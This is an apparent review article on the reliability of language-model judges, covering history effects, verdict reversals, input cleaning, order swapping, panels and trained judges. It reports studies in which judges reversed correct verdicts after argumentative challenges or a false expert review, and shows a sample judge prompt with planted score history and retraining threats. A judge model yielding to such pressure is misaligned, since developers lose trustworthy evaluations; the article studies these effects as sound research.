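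Each of the 63 items appeared on its own and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit ran each prompt ten times, for a total of 84,088 calls, and compared the most common answer with and without the history. The answer changed in 15.3% of comparisons overall and in 29% of those about code. Five earlier judgments had about as much effect as fifty.

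The direction of the effect is less clear. Temkit concludes that history pushes judges toward "no", by about five percentage points on average. But by the paper's formula, a history of mostly "no" answers made "no" 11 points less likely, and an evenly split history made it 10 points less likely. A history of mostly "yes" answers made "yes" 5 points more likely. If the formula is correct, every kind of history made the judges more lenient on average. A separate measurement of word probabilities in two small models supports this reading, since "yes" became more likely after both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories.

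With no history, those two models gave "yes" an average probability of only 13–14% on the code samples, although Temkit had written a third of the samples to be clearly good. The judges may have been too harsh without the history, and adding it may have made them more accurate. The experiment is good evidence that earlier verdicts affect later ones, but not that removing the history makes a judge more accurate.

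### Challenges after the verdict

*Stability vs. Manipulability* tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 100 pairs of answers. The judges almost never changed their verdict when they saw the same prompt again or received a neutral request to reconsider. About half of the verdicts reversed when the researchers argued for the rejected answer. Claims that experts disagreed were the most effective. Where human preferences were available, most reversals moved away from them.

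In another version of the test, the judges received an argument for an answer chosen without regard to their first verdict. About a fifth of the verdicts reversed, but the judges moved away from the answer the argument supported about as often as toward it. They may have treated any argument as a sign of a mistake, even one that supported their verdict.

The simplest protection is to record the verdict and end the conversation. If someone finds a real error, a fresh judge can consider the objection without seeing the first verdict.

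### Cleaning the input

Temkit recommends judging each item in a new conversation, so that the judge sees neither earlier verdicts nor challenges to them. Where this would cost too much, Temkit suggests mixing items likely to pass with items likely to fail.

The evidence for mixing good and bad items is weak. When a judge worked through a list sorted from good items to bad, its rate of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%. Temkit attributes this to the growing history, but an unbiased judge would have shown a similar rise because the bad items came last.

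Within each fresh context, the developer also has to remove irrelevant labels and metadata. It is safer to have a program build the prompt from a short list of permitted fields than to delete known problems from a full record, because deletion misses anything nobody thought of. Suppose a system would otherwise send the judge this input about answer A from the bread example:

> You grade answers for a cooking website. Models with low scores will be retrained.
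>
> Results so far in this session: 9 of 10 answers rejected.
>
> Question: Why does bread go stale, and what can I do about it? I don't have a freezer.
>
> Answer (author: SmallChef 2; attempt: 3; prior score: 4): "Starch in the crumb recrystallises as the loaf ages. Freeze whatever you won't eat within two days."
>
> Expert review: This answer fails. Bread goes stale even in a sealed bag.
>
> Rate how much the answer helps the person, from 1 (useless) to 10 (excellent). Reply with the number only.

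After cleaning, the input would be:

> You grade answers for a cooking website.
>
> Question: Why does bread go stale, and what can I do about it? I don't have a freezer.
>
> Reference fact: Bread goes stale even in a sealed bag.
>
> Answer: "Starch in the crumb recrystallises as the loaf ages. Freeze whatever you won't eat within two days."
>
> Rate how much the answer helps the person, from 1 (useless) to 10 (excellent). Reply with the number only.

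The remark about the freezer stays in the judge's input because it makes the answer's only tip useless, and the judge should lower the score for that. The expert's comment combined a verdict with a fact, and only the fact stays, once someone has checked it. A judge that deferred to the expert might have missed that this fact supports the answer's explanation.

The judge's input should also omit the author's identity. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested judges by labeling answers as written by a human, a language model or an expert. According to Brown and colleagues, such labels lead judges to trust experts most and language models least. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extends the method to labels for the author's gender and educational status, and checks whether the judge's reasoning mentions the labels' influence.

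### Proof-Before-Preference

Sometimes a developer can't remove a label, or doesn't know that it is a problem. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, propose a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference, which makes the judge commit to its evidence before it states a preference:

1. **Collect evidence.** The judge writes notes on each answer's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes or cites the passages that support them. It gives no scores or verdict yet.
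2. **Lock the notes.** The judge can't change them or add new evidence later.
3. **Score.** Using only the notes, the judge gives each answer 0 to 5 points on each criterion.
4. **Rank.** The answer with the higher total wins, and the judge's explanation must refer to the notes.

The researchers tested five small judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on pairs of summaries. In most tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was better. Labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older type of summarising program. The researchers first swapped the labels, then revealed the correct ones and checked whether the verdict changed.

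| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Four criteria, no locked notes | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

The improvement is large, but the test resembles challenging a judge after it has decided. While the labels were swapped, judges with the ordinary prompt barely shifted toward the summary the labels favored, so many of the later changes may have been reactions to the correction itself.

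When the judges saw no labels, they called 82–94% of the equal pairs ties with Proof-Before-Preference and almost none with the ordinary prompt. A tie is the right verdict for two paraphrases, but a judge that calls ties so readily might also miss small, real differences. These tests don't measure how often that would happen.

Giving judges criteria without locking the notes sometimes made them easier to mislead. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, its share of wins rose by 9–14 percentage points with the criteria alone, 4–11 with the ordinary prompt, and at most 2 with Proof-Before-Preference. A judge asked about completeness may mistake padding for detail. The criteria were the same for every pair, so this result isn't direct evidence against rubrics written for a particular question.

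Brown and colleagues tested a similar idea with much less success. They made Claude Sonnet 4.6 list the task's requirements, cite evidence for each one and pass the work only if it met them all. The false expert review still overturned 16% of correct verdicts, down from 18%. Proof-Before-Preference may work better because the verdict follows from the scores, which makes it harder for the judge to override its own findings. The judges and tasks were also very different, so a direct comparison on current models would be useful.

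Locking the judge's notes can't remove a bias that already affected them. In Tapwal and colleagues' published prompt, the judge sees the labels while it collects evidence. Hiding the labels during that step would combine locked notes with a cleaned input.

### Context that the judge needs

Cleaning the input can also remove useful information. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, four small open-weight judges rated answers from 1 to 5 with and without the correct answer in the prompt. Including it widened the average gap between known-correct and known-wrong answers from 1.59 points (3.91 versus 2.32) to 3.30. The test overstates the benefit of including the correct answer, because the known-correct answer was identical to the one in the prompt and the judge only had to notice the match. A differently worded answer would be harder to check.

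In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in a more realistic setting. They gave 13 judges 194 requests containing slang or references to events from after July 2024. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge misses unsafe requests or flags safe ones.

The researchers also shuffled the explanations so that they no longer matched the requests, and F1 did not drop notably. This counts against the strong claim that judges can't ignore irrelevant text, although F1 can stay steady even when individual verdicts change in both directions.

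The type of text probably matters. The shuffled explanations implied nothing about the right verdict, whereas the sentence in Brown and colleagues' main experiment stated one. They also tested a note that named a source but made no claim, and it had about the same effect as neutral text of the same length. It therefore makes sense to remove claims about the verdict first, though statements about consequences can also shift verdicts.

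Some information can both help a judge and bias it. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, judges rated answers after reading what six other participants had said about the question. Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when those remarks were all correct and lower ratings when they were all wrong, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini did the reverse, so no single correction would work for all three. The paper suggests that the judge first rate each answer without the remarks, then read them and report whether its rating changes. The developer gets an independent rating and can see how much the remarks changed it.

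Brown and colleagues object to hiding earlier opinions altogether, because an opinion can prompt a judge to check something it had missed. Such checks accounted for about a third of the helpful reversals in their experiment. They want a judge that accepts an earlier verdict only when its own investigation confirms it, but none of the remedies they tested achieved this.

Removing an author's name may not hide the author, because writing style can reveal who wrote an answer. Panickssery and colleagues (2024), cited by Brown and colleagues, found that language models recognize and favor their own writing. A developer could have another model rewrite every answer in the same style, but the rewriting might add or remove mistakes, and the judge would no longer be grading the original answer.

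## Repeating the judgment and combining the verdicts

A developer can delete an old score from the judge's prompt, but some context always remains. One answer has to come first, the instructions have to be worded somehow, and some model has to do the judging. Each of these choices can shift the verdict, and none has a neutral option.

People who favor repetition expect these shifts to cancel. If an answer gains from coming first, it should lose about as much from coming second, and the biases of different wordings and judge models may balance out too. Repetition doesn't require knowing why a verdict shifts, and it needs no training, only more model calls.

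### Order swapping

Order swapping uses the order-reversal test to reduce position bias. An answer wins overall only if it wins in both orders; otherwise the result is a tie.

Suppose a judge compares chatbots X and Y on 100 questions. X gives the better answer to 40 of them, Y gives the better answer to another 40, and the answers to the remaining 20 are equally good. The judge has two faults. When the answers are equally good, it picks whichever comes first. On 15 of the 40 questions that Y answers better, it picks X regardless of order because X's answer is longer.

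| | X wins | Y wins | Ties | X's share, counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| X always first | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75% |
| Y always first | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55% |
| Both orders, tie on disagreement | 55 | 25 | 20 | 65% |

Swapping removes the order effect, because the 20 equal pairs become ties. But the judge makes the 15 length errors in both orders, so X still gets 65% instead of 50%, and a hundred more runs would not change that.

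The tie rule can also discard correct verdicts. When a judge picks a different winner in each order and one answer is better, one of its two verdicts is right. A single call in a random order would be right half the time on such pairs, while a tie is always wrong. If t is the share of flipped pairs that are true ties, the tie rule is right on t of them and a single call is right on (1 − t)/2. The rule therefore improves accuracy only if t is more than one third.

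### Nine strategies on five judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt as the baseline. The main test used 400 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench that people had already judged. In the rubric strategy, the judge scored answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. These criteria were the same for every question, so this strategy doesn't test the question-specific rubrics that Feng and colleagues recommend. The combined strategy put the rubric and step-by-step reasoning into one prompt and ran it with the two answers in both orders.

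The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Swap alone | Rubric alone | Reasoning alone | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
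| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Combining the rubric with the swap raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama, but made almost no difference for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rubric alone added at most 2.2 points, and the swap alone added between 0.7 and 4.7.

With 20 comparisons against the plain prompt, a few gains could look significant by chance. After correction for this, the combined strategy's gains for Claude and Flash remain significant in both of Soumik's statistical tests. Claude's gain from reasoning alone remains significant in one test, and no other gain is significant in either.

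Ties may explain part of the improvement. People called 24% of the pairs ties, so a judge that never called one could agree with them at most 76% of the time. With the plain prompt, every judge except Claude called ties on only 3–4% of pairs. The swap and the combined strategy raised their tie rates to 13–21%, which would increase agreement even if the judges became no better at picking winners. Claude already called as many ties as people did, but apparently often for different pairs. Reasoning cut its tie rate to 4%, and its agreement with them rose.

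The results were very different on 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is always clearly better. Since none of these pairs is a true tie, the tie rule can only turn correct verdicts into errors. Swapping alone lowered every judge's accuracy, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The combined strategy, one of the best for Llama on MT-Bench, cut Llama's accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5% to 53.5%. Soumik advises against swapping on pairs like these. That makes sense if the system must pick a winner, but a developer who can send doubtful pairs to a person may prefer that the judge declare a tie rather than guess.

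Soumik also measured a real bias similar to the length errors in the example above. The judges compared two versions of the same text, one formatted with headings and lists and the other in plain prose, in both orders. A score of 1 means the judge always chose the formatted version, and 0 means no preference. Every judge except GPT-4o scored between 0.40 and 0.76. Order swapping changed these scores by at most 0.06, because a judge that favors formatted text chooses it in either position. With the combined strategy, Claude's score rose from 0.68 to 0.73, although its agreement with people improved more than any other judge's.

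### Small order bias but many reversals

Soumik describes position bias as negligible, at no more than 0.04 for any judge. But in SAGE, an audit by Feng and colleagues, even the best judge was inconsistent on a quarter of hard pairs. Both results can be true because the studies measure different things.

Soumik gave the judges 50 pairs of identical answers and measured net bias as the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second. A judge scores 0 if it calls every pair a tie, which is easy when the answers are identical, or if it picks each position equally often. SAGE uses pairs of different answers, and its IPI counts flips in either direction. If a judge flips on 30 of 100 pairs, 15 times toward the first answer and 15 toward the second, its net bias is 0 and its IPI is 0.30.

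Soumik's MT-Bench results also contain many reversals. GPT-4o called 14 ties with the plain prompt and 83 after swapping, so reversing the order of the answers probably changed at least 69 of its 400 verdicts, or about 17%. The same calculation gives 8–13% for the other judges.

A leaderboard averages many verdicts, so the net bias toward the first or second position matters most. Showing each pair once in a random order removes this bias from the average without doubling the number of judge calls. Choosing which answer a user sees depends on a single verdict, which the order can still change even when the net bias is small.

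### Repeating the same prompt

Running an identical prompt several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compared each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times. Overall, about 14% of runs disagreed with the majority verdict for their pair. The rate was 23.6% on the 15 least stable pairs and 2.9% on the other 14. The protocol randomized the order of the answers between runs, so some of this variation may be order sensitivity.

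Setting the temperature to zero reduced the overall rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. At the default temperature of 1, it took three runs to match the 50-run majority 90% of the time and eleven to match it 95% of the time. On the 15 least stable pairs, reaching 90% took fifteen runs.

A verdict that matches the majority can still be wrong, because repetition strengthens whatever tendency the judge already has. If a judge picks one of two answers in 70% of runs, a majority of eleven runs picks that answer about 92% of the time, whether it is the better answer or the worse one.

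### Repeating with different wordings

Repeating one prompt also can't show how much the verdict depends on the prompt's wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* included a second prompt that reworded the request, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. But the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the rewording may not have caused every change.

*JudgeSense* isolates the effect of wording more carefully. Its 880 items each come with two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" A judge answers under each instruction twice, so the paper can subtract random variation:

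loss = (agreement when the prompt is repeated) − (agreement when the prompt is reworded).

Across 25 judges, the average loss was 18.1 percentage points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. It was 5.7 points for checking facts, 4.5 for choosing the response people preferred and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. When the analysis allows for similarities between models from the same company, only the losses for coherence and fact-checking clearly exceed the paper's 2-point threshold for a meaningful effect.

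Some judges that give identical ratings when a prompt is repeated are very sensitive to its wording. Llama 3 8B gave the same coherence rating every time the prompt was identical, but rewording the prompt changed 33% of its ratings. Claude Opus 4.7 matched its earlier rating 92% of the time on repeats and 74% after rewording. Coherence was still the most affected task when the analysis reduced the five-point scale to two levels, so the number of available scores doesn't fully explain the instability.

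These results suggest that pointwise scores would benefit most from averaging over several wordings of the instructions. But *JudgeSense* measures the instability without testing whether averaging reduces it, and nobody independently checked that its paired instructions mean the same thing. Any difference in meaning would inflate the measured instability.

Wording can also push verdicts in a particular direction. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2026) uses symmetric pairs of prompts to study how positive and negative phrasing skews judgments on four high-stakes tasks. For example, a judge that tends to say yes would call the same answer safe when asked "Is this answer safe?" and unsafe when asked "Is this answer unsafe?"

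Asking both questions works like order swapping. The developer reverses the second reply, keeps the verdict if the two replies then agree, and otherwise treats the answer as undecided. If the developer forgets to reverse the reply, a consistent judge would look inconsistent. An earlier version of *JudgeSense*, since withdrawn, had a similar flaw. One of its instructions swapped the meanings of the two replies, which inflated the measured disagreement.

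Balancing the phrasing may be safer than telling a model to resist its influence. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that simple prompt fixes made models more sensitive to framing in decisions such as legal rulings.

### Panels and debates

A panel combines the verdicts of several models, in the hope that models with different training have different biases. In SAGE, Feng and colleagues tested a strong panel (Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-235B) and a weaker one (Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.1). They also tested ChatEval, a debate in which copies of one model play a critic, a psychologist and a scientist and respond to each other's arguments.

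| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, easy | TOV, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong panel: best member alone | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.091 | 4.079 |
| Strong panel | 0.067 | 0.245 | 1.022 | 3.897 |
| Weaker panel: best member alone | 0.133 | 0.415 | 2.091 | 6.571 |
| Weaker panel | 0.116 | 0.400 | 1.769 | 6.448 |
| Qwen3-4B alone | 0.129 | 0.386 | 1.952 | 5.849 |
| Qwen3-4B debate | 0.334 | 0.651 | 5.105 | 10.050 |
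| Qwen3-30B alone | 0.180 | 0.649 | 2.715 | 9.780 |
| Qwen3-30B debate | 0.261 | 0.518 | 4.080 | 8.395 |

The panels were 2% to 15% more consistent than their best members. On the hard set, the improvement was only 2% to 4%, although a panel needs three times as many calls as a single judge. The weaker panel remained far less consistent than Gemini-2.5-Pro alone, so a better judge is likely to be a better choice than a panel of poor ones.

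Debate made Qwen3-4B much worse on both sets, raising its TOV on the easy set by 162%. Feng and colleagues tried one round instead of two, a member of the general public in place of the psychologist, and simultaneous arguments, but every version was worse than no debate.

On the hard set, Qwen3-30B had a lower IPI with SAGE's standard prompt (0.413) than with debate (0.518). It seems to be an exception because debate lowered its IPI by 20% from a baseline of 0.649, but that baseline matches the model's score without an explanation before the verdict.

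Votes can cancel each other's errors only if the voters err separately, and debaters who read each other's arguments don't.

### Errors that judges share

Judges that never communicate can still make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right on 75% of pairs and err independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time. If they all err on the same pairs, the majority is still right only 75% of the time.

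Recent evidence suggests that judges share many of their errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted rating and writes no text. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of human ratings, covering material such as essays and dialogues, and checked how the LLM judges had rated the same items. Of the 252 LLM verdicts, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

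Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the label. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. But across all of Jev's errors, not just the confident ones, the LLM judges repeated its answer more often than chance on each of the seven sets. None of the juries tested, which took the median of the judges' ratings, was significantly more accurate than its best member.

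Kohli, whom *JudgeSense* cites, estimated that nine leading judges from seven model families provide only about two independent votes' worth of information. The usual formula for n equally correlated votes is

independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. Nine judges are worth two votes if ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.3 votes.

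Large panels still make many mistakes. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026), the majority vote of 5 to 17 judges was wrong on 19% to 37% of items, depending on the benchmark. In one case from Chatbot Arena, every judge chose the answer that people had rejected.

Ba and colleagues use repeated judgments to decide which verdicts to trust. Their method, SCUR, gives each item a risk score without using correct labels. The score rises when the panel is almost evenly split, when a judge's verdict differs from what the others' verdicts predict, or when changes such as reversing the order of the answers are likely to shift the verdict. SCUR gave the unanimous mistake a score of 0.967 out of 1 because it rated that verdict as extremely sensitive to order.

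On Chatbot Arena, the panel's verdicts were wrong on 34% of all items but on only 20% of the half with the lowest risk scores. A simpler score, based only on how close the panel's average probability was to 50%, reduced the error rate to 23%, so it provides much of the full method's benefit. The half with higher risk scores would still need a person or a better judge.

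## Training the judge and having it reason longer

Training changes the judge itself, unlike order swapping and panels, which also need extra calls for every verdict. Its supporters argue that rubrics, warnings and swaps each counter the effects of a known bias but leave the bias in the model.

Training can reduce bias because the judge is rewarded for correct verdicts. Suppose the training examples compare two answers to a question about bread, and the correct verdict is always A. Answer A appears first in half of the examples and second in the other half, sometimes with headings and sometimes without. A judge that relies on position or headings will often be wrong, so training discourages it from using either. With enough varied examples, only the content of the answers predicts the right verdict. The training is done once, and the finished judge needs a single call per comparison.

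### FairJudge step by step

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The training data come from JudgeLM-100K, a large set of questions with two scored answers each. The researchers removed pairs in which both answers were poor and raised the share of hard pairs from 6% to 17%. Training then has three stages:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns to reproduce example outputs. Each example contains a question, two answers, an explicit rubric, reasoning and a verdict. In some examples the model has to produce the rubric too.
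2. **Direct preference optimization (DPO).** The model learns to make the better of two outputs more likely. Both outputs here are judgments of the same answers, after a change in order, length or formatting that leaves the meaning intact. The better judgment follows the rubric, and the worse one falls for the change.
3. **Group relative policy optimization (GRPO).** The model produces several outputs for one input, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward aims to bring pointwise scores and pairwise verdicts into agreement.

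The published reward formula only does this indirectly. It compares each output with reference scores from the dataset, never with the judge's own output in the other format. A pairwise verdict earns 2 if it matches the order of the reference scores and 0 if it doesn't. A pointwise score earns

reward = max(0, 2 − |reference score − judge's score|).

Suppose the reference scores are 7 for answer A and 6 for answer B. A judge that prefers A in the comparison but scores both answers 6 is inconsistent, yet it receives 5 of the 6 possible points. The comparison and scoring formats will agree only as far as both match the reference, so a biased reference could produce a judge with the same bias in both.

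The table shows how often the 8B version agreed with the labels in three test sets. People labeled the PandaLM set, while the other two share a source with the training data.

| Version | PandaLM | JudgeLM | FairJudge's own benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.6% | 73.8% | 66.4% |
| All three stages | 76.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% |
| Without supervised fine-tuning | 74.1% | 76.3% | 68.6% |
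| Without DPO | 75.7% | 77.6% | 68.2% |
| Without GRPO | 74.5% | 76.8% | 68.9% |

The full method scored 5 to 7 points higher than the base model. On PandaLM, the trained model also beat Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model nine times its size, which scored 72.8%. Leaving out any one stage lowered the score by only 1 to 3 points, so the model seems to learn some of the same things from different stages.

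These figures measure accuracy, and there is less direct evidence on consistency. Agreement between scores and comparisons rose from 60.6% to 65.5%, the best result of the nine models tested, but there is no ablation for this measure, so the gain may not come from GRPO. Yang and colleagues also report no order-reversal rate, although position bias is one of the faults they set out to remove.

### Six trained judges in SAGE

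Feng and colleagues measured order reversal in SAGE for six trained judges and the models those judges were trained from. Each table cell gives IPI before and after training.

| Trained judge | Starting model | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | Change, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.530 → 0.245 | 0.687 → 0.490 | −29% |
| M-Prometheus-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 → 0.213 | 0.815 → 0.528 | −35% |
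| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | Mistral-7B | 0.399 → 0.368 | 0.765 → 0.592 | −23% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 → 0.125 | 0.573 → 0.440 | −23% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 → 0.369 | 0.815 → 0.643 | −21% |
| JudgeLRM-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.530 → 0.515 | 0.687 → 0.757 | +10% |

Five of the six trained judges became more consistent on the hard set, and most improved by more than self-written rubrics achieved. But the starting models were very inconsistent. Qwen2.5-7B failed on 82% of hard pairs, while tossing a coin would fail on half. Qwen3-4B, a newer and smaller general-purpose model, did better than all six without judge training, scoring 0.388 on the hard set. For a developer with an old judge, switching to a newer model may help more than training.

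Training had no consistent effect on contradictions between pairs. The part of TOV that order sensitivity doesn't account for fell from 0.27 to 0.04 changes per question for Skywork-Critic but rose from 0.09 to 0.63 for Prometheus-7B-V2.0.

JudgeLRM-3B is the exception. The training prompt in *JudgeLRM* (2025) included an instruction to avoid bias from order, length and style. Feng and colleagues blame the labels instead, which came from JudgeLM-100K, the dataset that FairJudge later filtered. In one example, the question is whether eating too many eggs can cause diarrhea. The answer "no" has a score of 2, while the other answer has a score of 4, even though it goes through several unrelated questions, including how to stop a dog from barking, before addressing the one about eggs.

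That label is bad, but it doesn't explain the result well. A learned preference for length would make the judge less accurate without raising its IPI. Labels that follow no consistent standard are a more likely cause of flips. JudgeLRM-7B improved with the same kind of training, and Feng and colleagues suggest that the larger model was robust to noisy data while the smaller one overfitted. They don't test this, and a handful of examples can't show how common bad labels are.

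### Training a judge to plan its criteria

Training can also be combined with writing the criteria first. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes EvalPlanner, a method in which a judge writes an evaluation plan, carries it out and then gives a verdict. The researchers started with 70-billion-parameter Llama models and question–answer sets where they already knew which answer was better.

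For each question, the model wrote five plans without seeing the answers. It then carried out each plan eight times, four in each answer order. Judgments with the right verdict served as the preferred outputs for DPO and those with the wrong verdict as the rejected outputs. After supervised fine-tuning and two rounds of DPO, the judge scored 93.9 on RewardBench, a benchmark of labeled preferences.

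In one published example, the task was to give the name and type of a venue from a sentence about a French pub called The Phoenix. The judge's plan was to check that each answer gave both items correctly and added nothing else, and it correctly rejected an answer that added the location and price. But the plan also contained a reference answer, "French pub", and the judge marked both answers down for writing only "pub". This didn't affect the verdict because it counted against both answers equally. If one answer had written "French pub", the judge's own guess could have decided the verdict.

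EvalPlanner doesn't fully set the standard in advance, either. The plans in its training data came from the question alone, but the trained judge has both answers in its input when it writes its plan, and it writes a new plan for every comparison. It could still tailor the plan to the answers, which a single rubric written from the question alone would prevent.

Later judges rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards the judge for its verdict and lets it find its own way of reasoning. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (*J1*, 2025) found that their judges improved by learning to outline criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck whether each answer was correct. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (*J4R*, 2025) adapted GRPO to account for answer order by treating equivalent prompts as the same starting point. Their 7B judge outperformed GPT-4o by 6.7% on benchmarks of reasoning tasks.

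Rewarding a judge for the correct verdict teaches it little about which criteria to use. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that such a reward gives the same credit to every word of the judge's reasoning. A judge that picks answer A about bread because "recrystallises" sounds expert gets the same reward as one that picks it after checking the cause of staling. The paper proposes written feedback that names the decisive criterion, so that training can correct the part of the reasoning where the judge chooses and weighs its criteria.

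### Longer reasoning without training

In SAGE, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, without new training, made its verdicts only slightly more consistent. This suggests that little of their instability came from the judge deciding too quickly.

Feng and colleagues also told the 13 general-purpose judges to give a verdict without an explanation. On the easy set, ten became less consistent, and Llama-3.1-8B's IPI rose by 65%. On the hard set, seven judges got worse and six improved, three of those six by about 2% or less.

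| Judge, hard set | IPI with explanation | IPI without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.467 | 0.349 | −25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.502 | 0.417 | −17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.460 | 0.417 | −9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.250 | 0.244 | −2% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.436 | 0.447 | +3% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.415 | 0.550 | +33% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.413 | 0.649 | +57% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation and top models can do without it, but the results don't fully support this. The three judges that gained most from dropping the explanation were all in the bottom five for consistency when they gave one, and GPT-4o mini, which was second from last, is not a top model. Perhaps some judges use the explanation to check the answers, while others use it to justify a preference based on the first difference they notice.

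The instruction also removed only the written explanation. Models such as Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 can reason before they reply, so their small changes are weak evidence of how models judge without reasoning. More reasoning also doesn't always reduce context dependence. Step-by-step analysis did not reduce anchoring in the tests by Kapetanovic and colleagues.

A trained judge may be able to skip the explanation with little loss in quality. FairJudge's third stage also trains the model to give short verdicts that match its full judgments. With short verdicts, the 8B version took 79 seconds to judge 1,000 items instead of nearly 17 minutes. Yang and colleagues call the loss in quality marginal but don't give figures.

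### Changes the judge wasn't trained on

Training examples can only cover changes that somebody thought to include, so a judge that has learned to ignore order and headings might still be influenced by an old score in its prompt.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested how far such training carries over. They worked with reward models, which output a score for an answer directly instead of writing a judgment. During training they paraphrased each answer and penalized the model for scoring the two versions differently:

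loss = (score − label)² + α × (score − paraphrase's score)²,

where a larger α puts more weight on consistency. They then tested the model on 28 kinds of changes, including typos, added quotation marks and renamed variables in code. The table shows how often it preferred the better answer.

| Questions | Original: standard training | Original: with paraphrases | Changed: standard training | Changed: with paraphrases |
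|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Training on paraphrases did help with other changes. One closely resembles the context problem, because it puts the better answer above the question with an instruction to ignore it. This change reduced accuracy less as α increased.

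The trade-off was lower accuracy on the original questions. On difficult chat questions, the gap between original and changed versions shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the originals. On safety questions, the model became more consistent but less accurate on both versions. Wu and colleagues argue that the original scores were partly inflated. In the benchmark's maths questions, for instance, correct and incorrect answers always used different formats, and swapping the formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

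*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead corrected a reward model's internal features after training. The researchers calibrated the correction on free-text safety warnings and endorsements inserted into the input, but the correction also reversed most of the flips caused by editorial notes with a different format and vocabulary. It worked less well on paraphrases from an unfamiliar model, though it also worked less well on paraphrases in general. Both studies suggest that robustness carries over to some new changes, but a developer would have to test each important one.

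### How trained judges age

The answers that judges evaluate also change as the models that write them improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, and the judge got credit only if it chose the correct answer in both orders.

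On olympiad-style maths problems, all nine combinations of judge model and training method did worse on newer answers than on older ones. Newer answers may be harder to judge, but a mismatch between training and test answers must also play a part, because judges trained on newer answers showed the opposite pattern in all but one case.

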